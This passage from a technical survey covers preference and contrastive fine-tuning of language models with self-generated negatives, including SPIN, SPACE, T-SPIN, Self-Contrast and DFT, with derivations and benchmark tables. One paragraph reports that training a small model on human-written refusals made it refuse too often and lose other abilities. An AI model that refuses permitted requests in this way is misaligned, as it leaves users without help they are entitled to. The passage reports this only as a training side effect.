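For a text whose tokens are all in the top 50, the mixture gains an extra factor, $\big(\prod_t S_t\big)^{1/\beta}$. Over 100 tokens with $\beta=5$, this factor is 0.82 if every $S_t$ is 0.99 and 0.36 if every $S_t$ is 0.95. The optimum therefore lowers the probability of texts that pass through positions where the reference model's distribution was spread out, whether or not the texts are good.

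When a true continuation contains a token outside the top 50, the loss has no finite optimum and rewards ever higher probabilities for rare tokens, though short training limits the effect. If 1% of the tokens in human answers fall outside the top 50, 63% of 100-token answers contain at least one, and a program could recognize those answers as true from that token alone. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are an idealization of what Feng and colleagues did.

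Cutting off rare tokens helps avoid easy negatives. Without a cut-off, sampling sometimes picks an absurd token, and the rest of the continuation may then follow from it. Liu and colleagues nevertheless sampled without a cut-off, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### False negatives

Many prompts have several good answers, but a dataset like Dolly gives only one, so some of the model's samples are likely to be false negatives that are as good as the true continuation or better.

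According to the mixture formula, a good answer does not lose probability if it is as common in the dataset as in the model's output. With unlimited data, it would appear as the true continuation often enough to offset its appearances as a negative. With only one true answer per prompt, that cannot happen on the prompt itself, so the good answer loses probability there unless training on similar prompts restores it. An answer better than those in the dataset would lose probability even with unlimited data, because it is rarer in the dataset than in the model's output.

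*Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that false negatives are most harmful when the model generated them, because it already gives them high probability and training then strongly penalises good text. The paper instead creates negatives by corrupting dataset texts with repeated patterns, which makes them reliably worse. CPO's equal starting weights remove only part of this problem, because lowering the probability of a likely text still changes the model's behaviour more than lowering that of an unlikely one.

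Even when a negative is worse than the true text, it can teach the wrong lesson if the two differ in more than quality. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in training a small language model to refuse unsafe requests. The developers first paired human-written refusals, as winners, with the model's own responses, as losers. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. These side effects did not occur when the developers prompted the model to write the winning refusals as well. Both texts then came from the same model, so the main remaining difference was whether they refused the request.

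### Filtering the samples: Self-Contrast

Liu and colleagues try to remove false negatives without a judge. Their method, Self-Contrast, samples 32 answers to each prompt from an SFT model, or 64 when it needs 16 negatives. A separate embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Self-Contrast uses these lists to compare each sample with the true answer, discards the closest samples because they may be good answers, and picks negatives at random from the rest. DPO then trains the model on the true answer paired with each negative.

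On two general datasets, UltraChat and Nectar, they discarded the closest 75% of the samples, leaving eight out of 32. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, they discarded only 25%. All the models were versions of Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

| Training | UltraChat, MT-bench | Nectar, MT-bench | HH-RLHF, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
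| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN, first round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

No person judged these results. The win rate is the share of 2,600 test dialogues in which a reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, scored the tested model's answer above the dataset's. GPT-4 normally grades MT-bench answers, but Liu and colleagues do not name the judge they used.

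Self-Contrast with one negative differs from SPIN's first round mainly in its filter, which adds about 0.2 points on MT-bench. Going from one negative to 16 adds another 0.12 or 0.13. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of these small differences is noise, but both gains appear on all three datasets.

The comparison with DPO on labelled pairs is less clear because other models wrote the answers in those pairs. DPO therefore differed from Self-Contrast both in using labels and in not training on the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues think the second difference was crucial. For UltraChat, the labelled pairs came from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Self-Contrast was also not entirely free of labels, since preference rankings had selected the true answers in Nectar and HH-RLHF.

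A fairer test of labels would apply them to the model's own samples. Liu and colleagues came close to this by using the reward model as the filter and keeping only samples it scored below the true answer. They report that the embedding filter performed worse than the reward-model filter.

The gains in chat scores also did not extend to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the UltraChat experiments, GSM8K accuracy fell from 38.7% after SFT to 37.6% with eight negatives, while DPO on labelled pairs raised it to 40.6%. Accuracy after SPIN's first round was 38.1%, although Chen and colleagues had reported an improvement of more than 10% on GSM8K from the same starting model. Liu and colleagues trained on fewer prompts and scored the answers with a different program, and either could explain the discrepancy.

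The HH-RLHF column also gives a rough estimate of how common false negatives are. Before any contrastive training, the reward model scored the SFT model's answer higher than the dataset's in 40% of cases. If those scores were right and the training prompts were similar, about 40% of unfiltered samples would have been false negatives. SPIN used unfiltered samples and still nearly doubled the win rate, so the training can evidently work despite many false negatives. The final model beat the dataset's answers in 85% of cases, even though training always treats those answers as the winners. The overshoot at $\beta=0.1$ could explain this, since it moves the model past the dataset in whatever direction separates the dataset from the model's samples.

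As Liu and colleagues filtered more strictly, keeping fewer and more distant samples, the reward model scored a steadily larger share of the negatives below the true answer. But MT-bench scores rose at first and then fell, because the most distant samples were often irrelevant or too easy to tell apart from the true answer. The best cut-off also varied between datasets, so finding it requires some measure of quality, even if training doesn't.

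Later methods stop assuming that every sample from the model should be treated as a negative. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each sample by a numerical reward and learns from both good and bad ones. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which text serves as the training target when the dataset's answer would be harmful to train on. Both methods have to decide which texts are good, a step that self-generated negatives were meant to avoid.

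### Whether good answers vary less than bad ones

Liu and colleagues support the use of many negatives with a theorem. It treats the gradient from a preference pair as a random quantity with one part from the good answer, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and one from the bad answer, with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the variances of the average gradient are

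$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{l}}_{l\text{ labelled pairs}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sigma_1^2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{m}}_{\text{one good answer, }m\text{ negatives}}.$$

Extra negatives reduce only the second term on the right, so even an unlimited supply is worth at most $1+\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$ labelled pairs. This limit is two pairs if good and bad answers vary equally, and ten if bad answers vary three times as much. The theorem assumes that $\sigma_1$ is far smaller than $\sigma_2$.

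Liu and colleagues support this assumption with examples. An arithmetic problem about tennis balls has one right answer and many wrong ones. A request for swear words calls for a refusal, while a bad reply could contain any swear word. Their third example, advice for insomnia, fits less well. They concede that it has no standard answer and say only that good replies tend to be relevant, organized and detailed, but two such replies could give quite different advice. The filter experiment gives some indirect support, since samples close to the true answer were more often as good as that answer, but it did not measure how much the gradients vary.

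The paper's own results suggest that $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ differ only modestly. It reports that Self-Contrast was competitive with DPO trained on about three times as many labelled pairs. If Self-Contrast achieved this with 16 negatives, setting the two variances equal with $l=3$ and $m=16$ makes $\sigma_2$ only about 1.6 times $\sigma_1$. The calculation is rough because MT-bench scores do not measure gradient error, but a factor of 1.6 is much less than "far smaller" implies.

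The proof also treats the negatives as independent of one another, but they all answer the same prompt, so their gradients probably share a component that averaging cannot remove. If that component accounts for a fifth of their variance and $\sigma_2=3\sigma_1$, an unlimited supply of negatives is equivalent to fewer than four labelled pairs instead of ten. The full formula allows a correlation $\rho$ between good and bad answers but keeps the independence assumption. With $\rho=0.2$ and the same ratio, it gives an impossible variance of $-0.2\,\sigma_1^2$ for unlimited negatives. The experiments are better support for using several negatives than the theorem is.

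### Discriminative fine-tuning

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, use sampled negatives in place of SFT rather than after it. Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), starts from a base model that has had only pre-training. It maximizes the probability of picking the true answer out of all possible texts:

$$P_d(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s_\theta(y,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau\big)},\qquad s_\theta(y,x)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

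where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the highest-scoring texts dominate the sum.

At $\tau=1$ the numerator is the model's ordinary probability of the answer. The denominator sums the model's probabilities for all texts, so it equals one. The objective is then exactly that of SFT, and the term meant to penalize bad answers vanishes. Guo and colleagues found that $\tau=1$ worked best for DFT, so any advantage DFT has over SFT at that setting must come from how the algorithm estimates the sum or from other training settings.

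To estimate the sum, the base model writes a few answers to each prompt after the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant." The settings are $k=50$, a limit of 320 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens. As in CPO, the model generates these negatives once, in advance. The algorithm weights each negative by its current probability divided by its probability when the base model wrote it, then divides these weights by a running average that it keeps for each prompt.

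Removing the running average lowered the mean score on seven benchmarks from 62.84 to 52.45. Guo and colleagues attribute its benefit to a more accurate gradient. The running average also lets training push less hard against negatives as they become improbable. Without it, the weights always average one, so the push stays equally strong. If the running average retains 15% of its old value and the negatives' weights fall to a tenth of that old value, the push drops from 1 to 0.43. This gradual weakening may prevent the collapse.

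DFT2, a version that takes less compute, scores answers by their average log-probability per token and doesn't need the base model's probabilities during training. With a single negative, its loss reduces to the difference between the two answers' scores, which is the unbounded loss that Chen and colleagues had rejected for SPIN.

The main comparison used the winning answers from UltraFeedback, and the preference methods also had the losing answers. Among these methods, SimPO uses no reference model, and KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

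| Training of Mistral-7B | Source of negatives | Mean of seven benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 61.79 | 49.72 |
| SPIN, without SFT first | Base model | 57.80 | 23.11 |
| DFT | Base model | 62.84 | 51.20 |
| DFT2 | Base model | 62.56 | 51.20 |
| SFT, then DPO | Labelled answers | 62.98 | 47.69 |
| SFT, then SimPO | Labelled answers | 62.06 | 43.81 |
| SFT, then KTO | Labelled answers | 63.04 | 51.94 |

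DFT beats SFT by about one point and comes close to the best preference methods. SPIN scores below SFT, and nearly all of the gap comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format. On the other six benchmarks, SPIN averages 63.6 and SFT 63.8. Guo and colleagues started SPIN from the base model, but its developers designed it to run after SFT, so the result mainly confirms that SPIN doesn't replace SFT.

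On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, DFT scored below DPO and SimPO trained on preference data. Guo and colleagues point out that GPT-4 favours long answers and that DFT's answers are shorter, but the win rate they report is already corrected for length. DFT therefore matches preference training better on benchmarks with fixed answers than on the judgements of quality that preference labels are meant to capture.

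DFT improved only slightly on SFT in mathematics. It raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.15% on GSM8K and from 28.2% to 28.34% on MATH, a harder set. More negatives did not always help. The mean score in the main comparison was 62.33 with one negative per step, 62.84 with two and 62.47 with four. Guo and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the training set had only 61,000 examples.

### Plausible but wrong answers

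Guo and colleagues found that the "unhelpful" instruction produced slightly better negatives than an instruction to be truthful, with mean scores of 62.84 and 62.35. They attribute the difference to harder negatives but did not separate difficulty from other differences. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) vary difficulty directly in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*

One method trains two separate add-ons to the same language model, one on questions with correct answers and one on questions with wrong answers. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice test, it scores each option by its log-probability under the first add-on minus its log-probability under the second. This lets researchers change the number and type of negatives without changing the correct examples.

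On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B answered 60.0% correctly before training and 66.3% after SFT on 6,615 correct answers. Adding an equal number of wrong answers raised accuracy to 81.2%. Most of this gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one.

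The most useful negatives were wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water" when the question asked which substance is a compound. Answers to other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%, above SFT. Since these phrases contain no science, some of the benefit must come from the subtraction itself, perhaps because it corrects for phrases that are probable after any question.

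The probabilities help explain why the near misses worked best. Training on correct answers raised their probability but hardly lowered that of plausible wrong ones. Training the add-on on wrong answers made those answers much more probable and unseen correct answers less probable. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the negatives taught it to separate true answers from plausible ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending to a passage, accuracy rose from 84.7% after SFT to 96.3%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so the second add-on may simply have learned to recognize machine-written text.

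The result favours negatives sampled from the model itself, since a model's own errors tend to be plausible. But Hamdan and Yuret knew that every negative was wrong, and they tested only how well the model chose between given options. Their pair of add-ons cannot easily generate text, so the experiment does not show whether near misses improve the answers a model writes as much as they improve its choices.

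When a program can check answers, negatives can be close to correct without any right answers being mislabeled as wrong. In one comparison, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models recall facts, has a model answer each question 16 times, then uses the most frequent wrong answer as the negative and the known right answer as the preferred one. Open-ended prompts have no such check, and the samples most like the true answer are the most informative negatives but also the most likely to be good answers.

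## Sampling new negatives after each round of training

CPO's stored negatives go out of date as training changes the model, because they don't include the new mistakes it makes. SPIN has the latest model generate new negatives for every round.

### The SPIN algorithm

SPIN starts from a set of prompts with true answers and a model, $\pi_0$, that has already had SFT. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest model, $\pi_t$, writes one answer, $y'$, to every prompt.
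2. The program freezes a copy of $\pi_t$ as the reference model.
3. Training starts from $\pi_t$ and adjusts the model to prefer the true answer $y$ to $y'$.
4. The result, $\pi_{t+1}$, writes the negatives for the next round and becomes its reference model.

The loss in the third step is the DPO loss with a reference model that moves from round to round:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

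Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. One player scores texts by how likely they are to come from the dataset, and an opponent tries to write texts that score well without moving far from $\pi_t$. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing images, train a separate network for each role, but SPIN needs only one. The opponent's best reply to a score function $f$ is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{f/\beta}$. If the score is the implicit reward, $f=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, this reply is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so training the first player also produces the next opponent.

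### Two theorems and a ceiling

The first theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that training stops only when the model matches the data, provided that $\beta$ is suitable and each round finds the true minimum of the loss. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the data distribution exactly and that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero. If $\pi_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the current model already minimizes the loss at any $\beta$, and another round changes nothing. If the two differ, the current model does not minimize the loss for some $\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove the second case by evaluating the loss at $p_{\text{data}}$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, that loss starts to fall at a rate proportional to the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the current model and the data, which is positive whenever they differ.

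The second theorem says how far a round moves the model if the loss is logistic and training reaches its minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the mixture from the previous section, now applied repeatedly. In the paper's notation the exponent is $1/\lambda$. Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{data}}$ and repeating the step $n$ times gives

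$$\frac{\pi_n(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{(1-1/\beta)^n}.$$

Each round multiplies the remaining log-gap by $1-1/\beta$. At $\beta=5$ the factor is 0.8, so 41% of the gap is left after four rounds. At $\beta=1$ one round closes the gap. Below $\beta=0.5$ the factor is less than −1, and the model overshoots by more each round. The table applies this to the invented prompt with three possible continuations.

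| Continuation | Starting model | Dataset | β = 5, one round | β = 5, four rounds | β = 0.1, one round | β = 0.1, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 52% | 56% | 91% | below 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% | below 0.01% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 18% | 13% | below 0.01% | almost 100% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the first round nearly eliminates C, so C almost never appears among the next negatives, and the second round gives it nearly all the probability. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in every round but the last. Their scores kept rising, so training must have stopped well short of the minimum in each round. SPIN is stable at that setting because of the small learning rate and short training, not because of the theorem. They recommend a larger coefficient as the model approaches the data, and they raised it to 5.0 in the last round.

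Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed dataset limits how good the final model can get. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's, the model can learn nothing more from the loss, and any better answer still counts as a mistake. They suggest a target distribution that changes over time, but somebody would then have to supply better answers or a way to recognize them.

### The results of 2024

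The main experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. This dataset contains 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from it and trained for two passes in each of four rounds. From the second round on, they added the previous round's negatives to the new ones, for 100,000 pairs. The average in the table covers the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

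| Model | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 |

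GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for nearly four-fifths of SPIN's total gain, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Its MT-bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

Sampling new negatives contributed to the higher average score in round two. When Chen and colleagues instead trained for more passes on the first round's negatives, the average levelled off after about two passes and never reached round two's level.

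The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ in round four, which moves the minimum of the loss much closer to the starting model. Smaller steps would have shrunk the gains even if the model had been far from its limit.

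The DPO model started from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. SPIN, which used no rankings, scored half a point lower than the DPO model after one round and 0.8 points higher after two. But the six tests have fixed right answers, so they leave out much of what people judge when they compare two replies. Running DPO on the rankings after SPIN still raised the TruthfulQA score by another five points and the average by 0.89.

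### Keeping old negatives in the mix

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker et al., 2024) reported that SPIN's performance was unstable. It also noted that SPIN's published code draws negatives equally from the last two models, whereas the formal algorithm uses only the latest. If a model stops making some mistake, its samples no longer contain it, and nothing in the loss keeps the mistake from coming back. Including samples from the previous model keeps the mistake among the negatives for another round.

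To test this, Alami and colleagues trained gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, with and without the older negatives. With negatives from the last two models, the leaderboard average rose over three rounds from 46.65 to 47.19 and 47.60. With negatives from the latest model alone, it stayed flat at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. More than half of the final difference came from GSM8K, where the scores differed by 3.1 points. Chance could account for a good part of that gap, since the GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points in the first round, when only one earlier model exists and the two settings are identical.

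Both of these runs used α-SPIN, a version of SPIN that adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is equivalent to replacing the reference model with a geometric mixture of the latest model and the original one. Alami and colleagues gave the latest model a weight of 0.95, because at weights below 0.8 the trained model stayed too close to the original to improve much. The penalty seemed to help on the humanities and science questions of MT-bench. Drawing negatives from all earlier models instead of two brought small further gains in some categories and a slight loss in reasoning.

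### SPACE

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN's stability on a larger scale in *SPACE*. They ran SPIN for five rounds with 50,000 UltraChat prompts, starting from both the pre-trained Mistral-7B and the fine-tuned Zephyr model, and averaged the scores on ten tests. Their own method, also called SPACE, scored higher than SPIN in every round.

| Model | SPIN from Mistral-7B | SPACE from Mistral-7B | SPIN from Zephyr-7B | SPACE from Zephyr-7B |
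|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| Round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
| Round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| Round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
| Round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
| Round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPIN's performance peaks in round three (iteration 2 in the paper, which counts from zero) and then declines. GSM8K accounts for three-quarters of Mistral's drop from its peak to the next round, with accuracy falling from 40.26% to 34.87%. The test has 1,319 problems, so a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but it could be specific to one training run.

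Instead of comparing two answers, SPACE judges each text separately, as a classifier that has to say whether the text is real or synthetic. Wang and colleagues allow any ratio of synthetic to real answers. With one of each, the ratio in their main experiments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

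The implicit reward here has $\beta=1$. The scores are therefore normalized for every prompt, which is the condition Ma and Collins found for such classifiers, and the loss is minimized when the model matches the data distribution. SPACE resembles the noise-contrastive alignment described earlier, except that it never pushes down the probability of the true answer.

SPACE begins to differ from SPIN once training is under way. Suppose the log-probability of the true answer has fallen by 2 and that of the negative by 5. SPIN with $\beta=1$ weights the update by the gap of 3 alone, so it pushes the true answer up and the negative down with the same small weight, 0.047. SPACE pushes the true answer up with a weight of 0.88 and the negative down with a weight of 0.007. This restores the true answer's lost probability, which SPIN lets fall as long as the negative's probability falls faster.

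Wang and colleagues also derive the average push on any text. For one synthetic answer per real one it is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{y}\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\pi_t(y\mid x)}\big(p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The theorem in the main text has the old model, $\pi_t$, in place of $\pi_\theta$ inside the bracket. The appendix ends with the version above, which is correct. In that version, the push vanishes when the model being trained matches the data, whereas under the main-text theorem it would continue past that point.

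Each round of SPACE took 0.83 hours to generate answers and 3.20 hours to train on eight H100 processors, or about 20 hours for five rounds. SPIN's four rounds took about 36 hours on eight of the older A100s, partly because the replayed negatives doubled the training time from round two on. Using more negatives improved SPACE's scores in fewer rounds but did not raise its final score. With three synthetic answers per prompt, the Mistral average after one round was 51.25 instead of 50.18, but after three rounds it was 51.83 in both settings. The extra answers lengthened each round from four hours to 11, and seven answers per prompt lengthened it to 18 without producing better results than three.

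The comparison starting from Mistral-7B, like the earlier one by Guo and colleagues, puts SPIN at a disadvantage because the model had not been through SFT. SPACE trains the model directly toward the true answers, which can partly substitute for SFT. When both methods start from Zephyr, which had already been through SFT, SPACE's best average is only 0.75 points above SPIN's best.

### Does SPIN's loss go flat?

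Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the form of SPIN's loss. As the model improves, its answers grow closer to the true ones, and in the extreme case $y'=y$ the gap is zero whatever the parameters are. The loss is then constant, so every model minimizes it and training can drift anywhere. They argue that any loss built only on the gap has this weakness.

If the model happens to write the true answer word for word, the loss on that pair is $\log 2$ and its gradient is zero. The pair therefore wastes computation but doesn't cause the model to drift.

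When the model's distribution matches the data, most pairs still consist of two different texts, at least for prompts with many possible answers. Let $d$ be the implicit reward of the true answer minus that of the negative. Both answers now come from the same distribution, so every pair is as likely to occur in the opposite order, and the average loss over the two orders is

$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(d)+\ell(-d)\big]=\log 2+\log\cosh(d/2)\;\ge\;\log 2.$$

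Equality holds only at $d=0$. The loss is therefore lowest only when every possible answer has the same implicit reward, and since probabilities add up to one, only the current model meets this condition. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% in both the data and the model. Half of all pairs then contain the same answer twice, and their loss is always 0.693. If training with $\beta=1$ moves the model to 60% and 40%, the average loss on the other pairs rises from 0.693 to 0.714, so the current model still has the lower loss overall.

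Chen and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that their process stops at the data distribution. The proof needs a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic one. With a linear loss, the terms for $d$ and $-d$ cancel and the average is flat. The average is also flat for the formula that Wang and colleagues give as SPIN's loss, which applies $\ell$ to each answer's reward separately and subtracts the second result from the first. SPIN's own paper instead applies $\ell$ to the difference between the rewards. SPACE and SPIN each have a proof that the method stays at the data distribution once it gets there.

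The timing of the scores doesn't fit the explanation well either. In the Mistral experiment, SPACE was 1.7 points ahead after the first round, when the model's answers were still far from the dataset's. The Zephyr results fit better, since the two methods were nearly level in round three and their scores diverged afterwards.

Something else must contribute to the instability, and finite data is a likely cause. At the start of every round, training gives each pair full weight, whether or not the true answer is better than the negative. If the model already matches the data, the resulting updates cancel out on average over unlimited pairs, but not over 50,000 prompts with one true answer each. As the model approaches the data, the systematic part of the updates shrinks while the random part stays about the same size, so the model increasingly learns accidents of the sample in later rounds.

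A small $\beta$ makes this worse. At $\beta=1$, the push on a pair drops to a fifth of its starting strength once the gap in log-probability has widened by 2.2. At $\beta=0.1$, SPIN's usual setting, the gap has to widen by 22. SPACE fixes the coefficient at 1, so if Wang and colleagues ran SPIN with its default, the two methods differed in this coefficient as well as in whether they score answers together or separately. Running SPIN with $\beta=1$ would help separate the two effects, as would counting how many samples are identical to the true answer.

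### T-SPIN

*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which shares several authors with SPACE, starts from the same explanation but proposes a different remedy. Its method, T-SPIN, keeps one answer to each prompt from the original model, $y_0$, throughout training. The model has to prefer the true answer to its latest answer, $y'$, and the latest answer to the original one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+w\,\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\big].$$

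The weight $w$ is zero in the first round, when the latest and original models are the same, and 0.1 afterwards. The second comparison is meant to give the model something to learn when the first no longer does. This assumes that each model writes better answers than the original, which nobody checks.

T-SPIN also drops the reference model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* found that under SPIN, the answer with the higher implicit reward had the lower probability in nearly half of the training examples. In T-SPIN the reward is the log-probability, so the answer with the higher reward always has the higher probability.

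The next table gives averages over ten tests for models trained from Zephyr-7B, which scored 38.56 before training. Some of the tests differ from those in the SPACE paper.

| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the original answers | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

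T-SPIN improves in every round and finishes 2.85 points above SPIN. Almost 90% of its gain over the starting model comes from GSM8K, which rose from 25.85% to 40.67%, and IFEval, which rose from 2.76% to 31.08%.

The middle column is evidence against the idea that a vanishing gap causes the decline. This version compares only the true answer with the latest one, so it should have the same problem as SPIN, yet its average dipped slightly in round two and then rose until the end. The original answers also helped most in round two, by 3.1 points, and by only 1.7 in round five. If they helped by replacing a comparison whose gap was shrinking, their benefit should have grown with each round. They may instead keep old mistakes from returning, as older negatives did for Alami and colleagues.

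Without the reference model, T-SPIN lacks SPIN's guarantee that a model matching the data stays there. In the first round T-SPIN's loss has only its first term, and by the argument behind SPIN's second theorem its minimum is at $\pi\propto p_{\text{data}}/\pi_0$. For the invented prompt this gives A, B and C probabilities of 44%, 37% and 19%, and those for A and B are further from the dataset's than the starting model's were. If the model already matched the data, the minimum would give every possible text the same probability. T-SPIN therefore depends on training stopping early, as SPIN does with a small $\beta$. In practice it did better than a version with the reference model in every round, whereas removing the reference model had badly damaged InfoNCA, the rating-based relative of CPO.

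The same experiments weaken SPIN's claim to improve on SFT. Chen and colleagues had found that one more pass of SFT lowered Zephyr's leaderboard average from 58.14 to 57.23. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, further SFT on the full 200,000 dialogues raised the ten-test average from 38.56 to 42.01, above every round of SPIN. SFT on only the 50,000 answers that SPIN used reached 40.65, about half a point below SPIN's best round. T-SPIN passed both SFT averages in its second round.

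Differences of a point or less may not be reliable, because two reports of the same SPIN experiment differ by more than that. Wang and colleagues and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* both give SPIN from Zephyr-7B an IFEval score of 14.46% after round three. After round five, the score is 11.75% in the first paper and 22.88% in the second. That discrepancy alone changes a ten-test average by 1.1 points, as much as SPIN's total decline from its peak in either paper.

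The rerun of SPIN may also have lacked some of the original safeguards. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* describes 50,000 synthetic answers per round, all from the latest model, whereas Chen and colleagues reused the previous round's negatives, lowered the learning rate and raised $\beta$ in the last round. All four papers used models released in 2023 or early 2024 with at most seven billion parameters, so their results may not apply to current models, whose answers can already be better than those in UltraChat.

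## Negatives borrowed from other examples in the batch

Batch negatives require no text generation. In Feng and colleagues' batches of 64, each prompt's negatives can be the true continuations of the other 63 prompts. For example, if a batch contains a question about when an airline started operating and another about how to bake bread, the baking instructions serve as a negative for the airline question.

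### What the comparisons cost

The probability a language model assigns to each token of a continuation depends on the prompt. So even if the program has already processed the baking instructions after their own prompt, it can't reuse the result for the airline question and has to run the whole text through the network again.

Embedding models, like the one Self-Contrast uses as a filter, avoid this by turning each text into a list of numbers separately. Each text therefore goes through the network only once, however many pairs it appears in. To score a pair, they multiply its two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

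| Training on a batch of 64 | Candidates per prompt | Sequences through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 1 | 64 |
| CPO with 11 batch negatives | 12 | 768 |
| CPO with all 63 batch negatives | 64 | 4,096 |
| Embedding model with all 63 | 64 | 128 |

In CPO, the reference model also has to process the 768 sequences, although it needs no gradients. The program can store the reference model's results for autoregressive negatives, which stay the same throughout training. It can do this for batch negatives only if it keeps the same pairings on every pass through the data. Borrowing negatives therefore saves only the computation needed to generate them. The program could also process each prompt once for all its candidates, but this would save little on the Wikipedia passages, where the prompt is only 15% of the text.

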